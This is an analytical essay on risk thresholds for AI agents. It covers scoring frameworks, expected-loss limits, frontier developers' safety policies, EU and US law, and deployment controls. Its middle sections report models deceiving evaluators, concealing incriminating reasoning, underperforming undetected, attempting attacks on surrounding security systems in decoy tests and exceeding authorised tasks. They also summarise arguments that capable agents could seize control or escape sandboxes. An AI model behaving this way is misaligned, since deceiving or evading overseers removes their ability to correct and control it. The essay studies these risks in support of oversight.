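With twelve dimensions, many agents will score a 3 on at least one. If each dimension had an independent 10% chance of a 3, 72% of agents would have at least one (1 − 0.9¹²). Real ratings are not independent, since an agent with wide system access probably handles sensitive data as well. If all twelve ratings rose and fell together, the share would be only 10%. TrustX rates seven typical agents and puts four in the highest tier, three in the middle and none in the lowest. Even a code-completion tool that only makes suggestions is in the middle tier, because it remembers the session and may see confidential code. The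 profiles are illustrations, not a survey, but they suggest that very few agents will be in the lowest tier.

The paper defends its rule against the complaint that it is too restrictive by arguing that flagging a risky property early gives developers time to build guardrails, which helps a product survive once regulation arrives. That may be true of each product, but it doesn't help a review team that has more highest-tier agents than it has time to review. Requiring two 3s instead of one would cut the 72% to 34%, but it would also drop the system with regulated data from the highest tier. A better fix is to let a single 3 place an agent in that tier only where that property alone is enough for serious harm, as with regulated data, and to require a combination elsewhere, such as irreversible actions together with a wide blast radius.

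TrustX also places an agent in the middle tier if its average rating is 1.5 or more. This step never changes the result, because an average of 1.5 requires at least one rating of 2 or 3, and any such rating already puts the agent in the middle tier or higher. An organisation adopting the scheme can leave the average out.

### Rating each risk separately

The framework from GovTech Singapore (also abbreviated ARC, but unrelated to TrustX's) applies its threshold to individual risks. An assessor lists what could go wrong with an agent and rates each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. The organisation picks a "relevance threshold", and the risks that pass it require controls.

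GovTech Singapore's *For Governance Teams* scores financial impact by dollar loss. A loss under $10,000 is impact 2, one up to $100,000 is impact 3, one up to $1 million is impact 4, and anything larger is impact 5. It describes likelihood in words, from "rare" to "almost certain". GovTech expects each organisation to adjust both scales.

The documents differ on how to compare a risk with the threshold. Khoo and colleagues set separate minimums for impact and likelihood, and a risk that exactly meets both counts as relevant. The guide for governance teams also uses separate minimums. GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* instead multiplies the two ratings and, in an example with a threshold of 3 × 3, keeps only risks that score more than 9. The table applies both methods to three risks of the refund agent.

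| Risk | Impact | Likelihood | Both ratings at least 3 | Product above 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays one customer $500 by mistake | 2 | 5 | Not relevant | Relevant (10) |
| A fraudster tricks it into 100 refunds, worth $50,000 | 3 | 3 | Relevant | Not relevant (9) |
| A thief steals its payment credentials and takes over $1 million | 5 | 2 | Not relevant | Relevant (10) |

The two versions give opposite answers for all three risks. A retailer that multiplies the scores would guard against everyday mistakes and stolen credentials but could ignore the fraud, while one that uses separate minimums would do the reverse. The versions differ on only these three of the 25 possible combinations, so an organisation could easily miss the difference. Both versions keep the same six of the 35 risks listed in GovTech's worked example, a fact-checking system.

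The guide for governance teams also suggests settings for three levels of caution, but for the worst harms its "aggressive" setting is stricter than its "moderate" one. A moderate organisation counts a risk as relevant if both ratings are at least 3. An aggressive organisation, which is supposed to accept more risk, generally requires an impact of 4 but also counts every risk with impact 5, however unlikely. It would therefore have to guard against the theft of the payment credentials, while a moderate organisation would not. The moderate setting needs the same exception for catastrophic impacts, which is easy to add.

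Rating risks separately is more practical than assigning a tier, because each risk that passes the threshold comes with its own list of suggested controls. But it can miss harm that accumulates. The impact scale doesn't specify a period, so an organisation has to decide whether to rate single events or monthly totals. One mistaken refund of $500 is impact 2, but a hundred of them in a month cost $50,000, which is impact 3. The organisation also needs to consider the combined size of the risks it sets aside, because twenty that each fall just short of the threshold may together exceed one that passes.

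### Ordinal scores and chosen weights

Ratings from 1 to 5 form an ordinal scale, which gives their order but not the distances between them. A 4 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, argues that multiplying or adding such ratings has no mathematical basis. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016) makes the same objection to risk scores in IT security. The levels could just as well be called A to E, and then it would be unclear what B times C meant or why the levels should be multiplied rather than added.

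The objection has practical consequences. Krisper repeats an example from the risk analyst Anthony Cox in which one machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another leaks ten pounds once a week. A matrix from a US military standard rates the first risk "medium" and the second "high", even though the first machine leaks 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much as the second.

The product version of GovTech's rule can make the same kind of error. A risk with impact 5 and likelihood 1 scores 5, while one with impact 2 and likelihood 3 scores 6 and ranks higher. The first loss is over $1 million and the second is under $10,000. The ranking can be right only if likelihood 3 is more than 100 times as probable as likelihood 1, and the verbal scale doesn't specify that ratio. Adding the ratings might be better. From level 2 up, each limit on GovTech's impact scale is ten times the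 one before. If each likelihood level were also ten times as probable as the one before, each step on either scale would multiply the expected loss by ten, and the sum of the two ratings would put risks in the right order.

The best reply is that a rule can use ordinal ratings without doing arithmetic on them. Separate minimums only compare each rating with a fixed level, which an ordinal scale allows. The objection doesn't apply to the TrustX rule either, since its average has no effect and finding the maximum takes only comparisons, though the rule works only if a 3 is serious on every dimension. The objection does apply to the weighted score and to the product version of GovTech's rule.

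Defenders of multiplied scores can also point out that precise figures often don't exist. Krisper concedes that people favour these matrices because they are simple and work with little data, and that even a fully quantitative method requires someone to choose a threshold. A score that only sorts agents into three tiers can also get many comparisons wrong without harm, as long as the errors don't move an agent across a threshold. This is a fair defence of rough sorting, but each scheme has to be checked for such errors.

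One way to check the tiers is to change the weights. If the 0.6 and 0.4 in the weighted score were both 0.5, and the thresholds stayed at 40% and 75% of the maximum, the refund agent would score 19.5 out of 35, still about 56%, so its tier is fairly solid. The human-approved agent with impact 10 would go from 14 out of 38 (37%) to 15 out of 35 (43%). That would move it from the lowest tier to the middle one, so its tier depends on the choice of weights.

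Who sets the weights and the threshold differs from scheme to scheme. *Recursive Governance* supplies its own weights, TrustX in effect weights all its dimensions equally, and GovTech leaves the threshold to each organisation. The British government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* makes senior leaders responsible for setting risk appetite and tolerance, which keeps the decision away from the team that wants the agent. A senior leader can have a view on how much money it is acceptable to lose, but can't easily tell whether a weight should be 0.5 or 0.6, because neither figure corresponds to anything the organisation could gain or lose.

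### Thresholds on expected loss

An expected-loss threshold is expressed in money rather than ratings. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an operator should intervene in an agent's work when the expected loss avoided is at least the extra cost of intervening.

For the refund agent, the intervention is a human review. Suppose that 1% of refunds are wrong, a reviewer catches 80% of the wrong ones, and each review costs $4. Reviewing a refund of *x* dollars avoids an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.8 × *x*. That equals $4 when *x* is $500, so the retailer's limit is right. If 2% of refunds are wrong, the limit should be $250. This calculation produces a limit the retailer can put into the software. It also uses the refund's dollar amount directly, unlike the weighted score and the TrustX rule.

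Xu and colleagues apply the idea to whole runs of an agent. Their software sorts the actions in an agent's log into types, rates each for features such as irreversibility and blast radius, and combines the ratings with facts about the customer to estimate a loss in dollars. They tested it on 1,000 real logs from coding agents. Intervening only when the estimated savings exceeded the cost sent 18.8% of runs to review and left an average loss of about $3,100 in the worst 5% of cases. A panel of AI reviewers had to send 51.3% of runs to review to reach the same average loss.

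The dollar figures in this test come from scenarios based on public incidents, because insurers don't yet have a record of settled claims for AI agents. Experts accepted 295 of the 300 loss labels. This supports the labelling rules, but the paper acknowledges that it doesn't validate the size of the losses. The score also predicts poorly which runs go wrong. It reached 0.637 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and a neural network trained on the same logs reached only 0.676. The results support the claim that selective review can beat blanket review more strongly than they support any estimate of what a run would cost.

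The method multiplies everything by irreversibility and assumes that an action that only reads data cannot cause a loss, which would be wrong for some agents. For example, the read-only document agent in the previous section would appear to carry no risk, although it could leak personnel files.

Expected-loss thresholds require probabilities, which an organisation can measure for frequent mistakes. If the retailer checks 1,000 random refunds and finds 10 wrong, the true rate is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%. With the costs above, that puts the right limit between about $280 and $1,000. The range is wide, but the retailer knows how wide and can narrow it by checking more refunds. A likelihood rating of 4 also contains a guess about probability, but it doesn't show how uncertain the guess is. Krisper recommends estimating a range for each input and simulating many outcomes, which produces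 a curve showing how likely losses of each size are.

Averages also hide rare disasters. Suppose the refund agent loses $8,000 a month through ordinary mistakes, and there is a one-in-1,000 chance each month that a fraud ring takes $200,000. The fraud adds only $200 to the expected monthly loss, though it is the event that could put a small retailer out of business. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) answers this problem with two conditions. Its rule lets an agent carry out an action only if

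E[L] ≤ min(δ, κ) and Pr(L > δ) ≤ ε

where *L* is the loss from the action, δ is the largest acceptable expected loss, κ is the cost of not acting, and ε is the largest acceptable probability of losing more than δ. The retailer could use separate amounts for the two conditions. For example, it might accept an expected loss of up to $10,000 a month, but require the chance of losing more than $100,000 to stay below one in 10,000. The agent would pass the first test and fail the second.

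Xu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the insurer's side. In their simulations, even an insurer with good estimates of average losses usually collected too little in premiums to cover its claims. Adding a charge for the worst 5% of losses raised its success rate from 4.5% to 79.8%, although fewer customers then bought the insurance. Insuring more agents doesn't fully solve the problem either, since a faulty model update can affect all of them at once.

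The choice of unit matters here too. *G-CARB* (2026) shows that an agent can satisfy a limit on harm per action while causing far more harm per run. For example, suppose an agent takes 100 actions per run, and 30% of its runs contain one harmful action. No run has more than 1% harmful actions, so the agent always meets a limit of 1% per action, even though 30% of its runs do harm. The retailer should therefore set its limit for the period over which losses matter to it, such as a month.

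Measuring risk in money can also leave out people who bear a loss but have no claim. If the refund agent wrongly rejects a request, the retailer saves money at the customer's expense, so the mistake would count as a gain under a threshold based on the retailer's own losses. Xu and colleagues count the losses a customer could claim under an insurance contract, which is broader than the operator's own costs but still leaves out harm to anyone the contract doesn't cover. An organisation can count customers' losses as if they were its own, and set separate limits for harms it is unwilling to price, such as disclosure of medical records.

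Expected loss is probably the best basis for the refund agent's limit, because its mistakes are frequent, small and easy to count. It is much less useful for harms that are rare and severe. If the agent pays 10,000 refunds without a large fraud, the true rate could still be as high as three in 10,000, so the record can't show that the agent meets a limit of one in 10,000. Xu and colleagues also restrict their method to agents with a defined role, fixed permissions and a history of comparable runs. A general-purpose agent has no such history, so its operator has to rely on coarse ratings and on limits to what the agent may do.

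## Thresholds for severe harm from frontier models

A retailer can estimate how often its refund agent makes mistakes by checking past refunds. Developers of frontier models, the most capable models, have no such record for the harms they fear most, and they can't wait for those harms to happen before acting. Their safety policies instead tie controls to a model's capabilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such policies.

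OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's staff work out how a model could cause such harm, what abilities it would need, and which tests would reveal them. For each automated test, they set an "indicative threshold" in advance, which is a score that suggests a model may have the ability being tested. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, weighs the scores alongside all other evidence and recommends a rating and safeguards. OpenAI's top leadership makes the final decision.

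OpenAI measures inherent risk by running these tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best tools available. A model that refuses to write attack code may still be able to write it, and someone may find a way around the refusal. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound because better tools may later bring out more ability. A model's success on a test is therefore stronger evidence than its failure, which may mean only that the testers didn't bring out the ability.

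Each rating applies to a model, so it covers every customer, however they use it. OpenAI repeats the assessment if it makes an important change to the terms of use. One such change is releasing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which lets anyone who has them remove the safeguards.

Three sets of thresholds matter most for agents. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI's framework is still on version 2, from April 2025, though Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company began rewriting it in August.

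### Automated AI research

If AI systems take over AI research, new capabilities could arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them. Anthropic would consider its threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled, plausibly because of automated research. Two years of progress would then happen in one, so if effective computing power normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold.

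OpenAI's top rating, "Critical", also has two alternative criteria. One is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The other is an improvement as large as the step from its o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace kept up for several months. The lower rating, "High", requires only that the model help every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, set one level at fully automating the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost, and another at substantially accelerating AI progress.

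These levels are far apart. If automation tripled the pace of progress from the same baseline, that would cross Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's fivefold speed-up.

No single test can show whether a model has crossed any of these thresholds. Benchmarks such as METR's time horizons measure performance on separate tasks, and deciding whether a model could replace a whole research staff still takes judgment. The pace of progress is easier to measure, but only once it has begun to accelerate, and OpenAI calls its own speed criterion a lagging indicator. Anthropic concedes that earlier and more measurable thresholds may be sensible. They seem necessary, because a safeguard that takes a year to build is of little use if the threshold is triggered only after progress has sped up.

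Developers also differ in what they require once a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI requires security controls against model theft at its High threshold. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a documented argument that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level. Google DeepMind (2025) extended that requirement beyond public launches to large-scale internal use of models that reach its research thresholds.

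Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development, use AI to search the logs for signs of sabotage, and publish reports on the risk. It also recommends that every developer at this level make a strong argument that even a state-backed team couldn't use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. But it doesn't commit to meeting that standard if other developers don't, because if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of AI development. It promises to delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

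Crossing Anthropic's threshold now mainly triggers plans and reports, and doesn't require the company to stop. One defence of this approach is that a promise a company would abandon under competitive pressure isn't worth much, while a candid report gives outsiders something to judge. OpenAI has a narrower exception, which lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival.

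### Autonomous cyberattack

OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity covers a model that removes existing bottlenecks to cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems, without human intervention;
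- it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

The tests combine automated benchmarks with attacks that experts supervise. The High threshold requires safeguards against misuse before public release and against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. The Critical threshold has the same "halt" rule as it does for AI research.

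Google DeepMind's version 3.0 set its level at the point where a model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. That is closer to a threshold on estimated risk, so applying it requires estimating how many attackers would use the help. Google DeepMind relies on what it calls early-warning evaluations, which are meant to show when a model is approaching a level. Anthropic's table of catastrophic thresholds has no row for cyberattack, although the company has other policies for harms outside the table.

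### Loss of human control

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, is unusual because it depends partly on how much authority the AI has been given. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are moderately capable of autonomous action and subterfuge. Such a system could commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The same model could meet this threshold inside Anthropic, where it might influence how the company trains its successor, but not when it handles customer service for a shop.

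The evidence consists of capability tests, alignment tests and a review of the company's monitoring. Anthropic thinks that early on, a developer may be able to argue simply that a model isn't capable enough to do lasting damage unnoticed. Once that argument fails, the developer needs monitoring, restrictions on what AI can change, and evidence that its models aren't inclined to deceive.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had two levels, both based on whether a model understands its own situation and can act stealthily. A model reaches the first when it could get around basic oversight, so that Google can no longer rule out that it would seriously undermine human control. It reaches the second when monitoring its outputs, including its written reasoning, no longer rules that out either. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong et al.,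 2025) describes five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Version 3.1 merged this risk domain with AI research, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, which also criticises Google for relying on internal judgment with little external accountability. The merger makes sense, since a model that does much of a company's research has unusual opportunities to undermine oversight.

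OpenAI's framework has no separate threshold for loss of control. It puts long-range autonomy, self-replication and the undermining of safeguards in "research categories", for which the company is still developing tests. These capabilities matter mainly once a model is rated High or Critical in another category. OpenAI must then show that a misaligned model couldn't cause the severe harm, perhaps because it lacks the autonomy or because monitors would stop it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the sections on safeguards commit the company to little because they don't specify how sure it has to be.

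### From test to consequence

OpenAI's cyber threshold has the fullest public record. In early August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in an unreleased model called Astra. By September 1, it had confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026).

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. On this test, Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

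OpenAI began responding before the rating was final. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, on the latest models meant for release. The pause was partly a response to a security breach involving another OpenAI model. OpenAI also isolated its training systems more strictly and began monitoring all uses of Astra that involve tools. If the monitor flags a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28 and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, with its advanced cyber abilities restricted to approved users.

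The halt was only partial, as OpenAI stopped some training but continued with smaller runs. It judged its own new safeguards sufficient less than four weeks after it first found that Astra might be Critical. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, an attacker who made five independent attempts of that kind would have about a 36% chance of succeeding at least once. Much therefore depends on OpenAI's other safeguards, which include classifiers that check requests and outputs.

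The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, later provided outside evidence. It built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, Zero Energy contained no weak route for the model to find. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

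| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |

The times come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The five hours in the title is the time of the fastest run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so its true success rate on this network is very probably above 78%.

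Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) explains that they in effect started with a foothold inside the network, though without login credentials. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no real users, but the effect of this is harder to assess because it left the models both fewer ways in and less to search.

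The institute concluded that its results support the Critical rating. The evidence is strong for one part of OpenAI's second condition, because both models invented attack methods with no human help. It is weaker for the rest, because a model that starts with a foothold hasn't shown that it can carry out the whole attack, and a network with nobody defending it is only partly hardened. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, another outside test, found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Both results can be right, because OpenAI's framework doesn't define "hardened".

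The rating is still reasonable. OpenAI's browser and operating system tests are relevant to the first condition, and meeting either condition is enough. Wrongly rating a model High is also a worse error than wrongly rating it Critical, because the model might reach the public with inadequate safeguards, whereas a mistaken Critical rating causes delay and annoys legitimate users.

An attacker also doesn't need a success rate near 100%. If active defenders cut GPT-6.2 Astra's success to one attempt in 100 and the cost per attempt stayed the same, a break-in would cost $16,800 on average, which is cheap for a criminal group. But one break-in is far from hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the range did not measure what an attacker could do next or how well the safeguards work. Its results support the judgment that the model needs strong safeguards, but don't show whether the ones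 OpenAI chose are strong enough.

### Thresholds on behaviour

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which was rated Critical. In late September 2026, it shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, also rated Critical, in November.

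Capability alone can't explain that sequence, because OpenAI had already decided that it could safely release a model with Critical capability. It apparently couldn't accept the same level of capability in a model that behaved worse. A capable model that tends to exceed its instructions can do harm even without a malicious user, and that tendency can change between versions. OpenAI built decoy tests in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of tests, while the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did.

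Behaviour is harder to measure than ability because a model can hide a tendency, especially if it recognises the test, but can't demonstrate an ability it lacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra puts less incriminating information into its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Astra could also underperform undetected when testers told it to. A clean record in decoy tests is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour for Astra than for a model that can't control its written reasoning.

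The alignment standard constrains OpenAI, because it stopped a planned release, but it is harder for outsiders to check than the cyber threshold. The Preparedness Framework defines Critical cyber capability but sets no level of deception at which OpenAI must hold a model back. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra passed the test that GPT-6.1 failed or an easier one. A published limit, such as a maximum rate of unauthorised actions on a fixed set of tasks, would help, provided OpenAI kept the tasks secret from the models.

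### Proposals for a ceiling

Some researchers argue for a limit beyond which nobody may build an agent, whatever the safeguards. They disagree about which quantity to limit.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, would base the threshold on autonomy. They describe five levels, from a model that has no influence on how a program runs to one that writes and runs new code. They argue that the risk to people grows as they hand over more control, and that semi-autonomous agents offer many of the benefits while leaving people some control. They cite a 1980 incident in which American warning computers wrongly reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and people averted a disaster by checking other sources.

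This ceiling on autonomy is easy to check, because autonomy is a design choice. But coding agents already write and run code, usually in a sandbox that limits what the code can reach. Banning an agent would gain little if its sandbox holds, since the agent is then no threat to anyone outside it. An agent that can get out was never as limited as its designers believed. Mitchell and colleagues are mostly concerned with agents that can go beyond limits set in advance, and that ability depends on an agent's capability as well as its design.

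In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues focus on agents that plan over long periods. A sufficiently capable agent trained to maximise reward over a long time would have reason to secure control of its rewards and stop people from interfering. Testing can't settle whether it would do so. If the agent recognises the test, it can behave well until deployment, and if the test gives it a real opportunity to take control, the test itself is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should forbid sufficiently capable agents of this kind. Regulators would set the threshold by the resources needed to build them, such as computing power.

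One reply is that reward shapes a model's behaviour in training without necessarily becoming its goal, as Alex Turner argues in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). If he is right, an agent trained on reward might never want to seize control of its reward. Another is that developers train today's agents first to predict text and then on tasks that mostly last hours or days, so a law would have to define "long-term". Both replies weaken the prediction that such agents would seek control, but testing would still be unreliable, because a model that has learned to deceive for any other reason could also behave well when tested. Anyone who rejects the ban therefore needs either tests that a deceptive model can't pass or controls that would work even if it did.

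Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes stricter requirements for AI systems that are strong in more of three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre argues that a system strong in only one or two of them can remain a tool, while one strong in all three could replace people and escape their control. A system strong in all three would need a formal case that the risk of major harm is below an authorised limit. Nobody could build or run a system that exceeded 10²⁷ operations in training or 10²⁰ per second in use until governments agreed to lift this cap on computing power.

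The cap on computing power is the easiest part of the scheme to enforce because computing power is measurable. It will also become outdated fastest, because better methods let developers do more with the same number of operations. The term "strong" describes what matters, but somebody still has to devise a test for it, and the result could depend heavily on the test.

All three ceilings face the objection Anthropic raises about its own policy, that if only careful developers comply, the others take the lead. The usual answer is that a ceiling has to be law, preferably in several countries. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal to set shared limits on how far future systems may exceed human abilities, and to raise them as developers show that their safeguards work. The first check would be how well people can monitor a model.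 This is an apt choice because GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, but OpenAI does not specify the threshold or what would count as passing.

### What the law requires

Laws in Europe and the United States now require developers to set thresholds, but mostly let them choose the levels.

The EU's AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An accompanying code of practice from 2025 is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way to demonstrate compliance. Developers that sign it must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't yet reached. They must also decide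 in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and may proceed only if the model's risk is within it. The code names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident could be a cyberattack that an AI system carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. OpenAI defines severe harm much more narrowly. A cyberattack that did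 $5 billion of damage would count as catastrophic under California's law but fall far below OpenAI's threshold.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments dropped that prohibition.

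California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own framework. The fine encourages companies to keep their promises, but also to word them vaguely, because a breach of a promise to act "appropriately" is hard to prove. The fine is small compared with the revenue from a frontier model, so embarrassment may be the stronger deterrent.

Companies can also keep their legal documents separate from their main policies. Anthropic handles the statutory definitions in separate compliance frameworks. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how its practices align with the European code and California's law. The document has a risk tier section for loss of control, for which the company's Preparedness Framework has no threshold, so the law seems to have filled a gap in the company's main policy. Judging a developer's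 commitments therefore requires reading both documents and checking which of them a regulator can enforce.

### Rules based on intended purpose

A different part of the AI Act classifies AI systems by their intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider specifies in its instructions and marketing. A system for screening job applicants or judging creditworthiness, for example, is high-risk, so its provider must meet strict requirements. A common objection is that this approach fits agents badly, because the user decides what a general-purpose agent is used for. A manager might ask an office agent to book meeting rooms one day and rank job applicants the next.

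The objection is weakest for agents with a fixed job. A refund agent and an agent that screens applicants could use the same model, so both would fall on the same side of a capability threshold. Classifying them by intended purpose correctly distinguishes them before either makes a decision about anyone.

Under the Act, a company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use also takes on the provider's duties. This rule works when the new use is a planned project with a budget and someone in charge, but it works poorly when a manager can start the new use by typing one sentence. An agent told to rank applicants, for example, can finish before anyone realises that the company has new legal duties. The provider can forbid such uses in its terms, but the agent can still carry them out unless the provider also blocks them.

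A deeper problem is that an agent's purpose is a poor guide to its authority. An agent that tidies a company's files has the same purpose whether it can only suggest deletions or can wipe the production database. Being able to delete more doesn't by itself make it high-risk under the Act. The rules for general-purpose models don't fill this gap, because they apply to the model's developer and not to the customer who grants the agent its permissions.

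Purpose therefore should not be the only trigger, but the objection doesn't justify dropping it. A regulator could keep the list of high-risk purposes and add a second trigger based on what an agent may do without approval, such as making irreversible changes to systems that many people rely on. A deployer can apply both triggers without a change in the law.

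## Matching controls to tiers

A tier has no effect until someone decides which controls it requires. A deployer usually can't change the AI model, but can decide which systems the agent reaches, how much money it can move, who checks its work, and how fast someone can stop it.

Published scoring rules put the refund agent in the middle or highest tier, but the retailer can't tell from either tier whether to lower the $500 limit, hire more reviewers or delay payments by a few hours. The choice depends on how each control would change the risk.

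### What each control changes

According to GovTech's *Controls for agentic systems*, every control should either make a failure less likely or limit its scope or severity. The table sorts the main controls for a deployed agent by these two purposes. An operator can tighten any of them as an agent moves up a tier.

| Control | What the operator can tighten | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Access rights | Tools, records, and how long credentials last | Both |
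| Approval gates | Which actions wait for a person | Lower likelihood |
| Spending and rate limits | Amounts per action, per customer and per hour | Less damage |
| Isolation | Systems and websites within reach | Both |
| Logging and monitoring | What the software records, and how soon someone looks | Less damage, if someone acts |
| Reversal | Backups, and how long payments wait before they leave | Less damage |
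| Shutdown | Who can stop the agent, and how fast | Less damage |
| Validation before release | Number of tests, and who runs them | Lower likelihood |

Catching errors and limiting damage are not interchangeable. A reviewer who catches 80% of wrong payments still lets the other 20% through at full size. A spending limit catches no errors, but it caps the loss even when nobody foresaw the cause. An agent whose worst mistake would be intolerable needs at least one control that limits damage, however good its reviewers are.

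Access rights are the easiest place to start. The refund agent needs to read orders and pay refunds, but not to change a customer's bank details. The payment software can also block any refund that exceeds the price of the order or goes to a card other than the one used for the purchase. A misread request can then cost the retailer no more than the price of a real order.

IMDA prefers software-enforced rules like these to instructions in the agent's prompt. An agent can still use a tool that its prompt forbids unless an access control blocks it. IMDA makes an exception for risks that fixed rules can't easily describe, such as harmful content, which another AI model may filter better.

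Credentials need limits too. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend credentials that expire when the job ends, and new ones for each high-impact action. A thief could steal at most $500 with a payment key that works only for a single $500 refund, but over $1 million with a permanent key.

Isolation restricts what an agent can reach, directly or through other systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim guidance on August 20, 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorized actions. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) describes the guidance's four levels of network access. At level 1, the agent can use the whole internet. At level 2, it can reach only approved destinations, and at level 3, only the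 service that runs its AI model. At level 4, it has no outside access, and the model runs inside the agent's sandbox.

The refund agent has to reach an outside payment service, so level 2 is the strictest it can work at. The read-only document agent from earlier could work at level 3 if all the files it needs are inside the sandbox. If that agent needed the web, an approved list of destinations would close the leak route that read-only permissions leave open, as Heaton points out. *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*, from the British accountancy body ICAEW, also advises organisations to restrict agents' internet access. It discusses an incident in an AI Security Institute test in which the agents had open access and human review was critical to limiting the damage.

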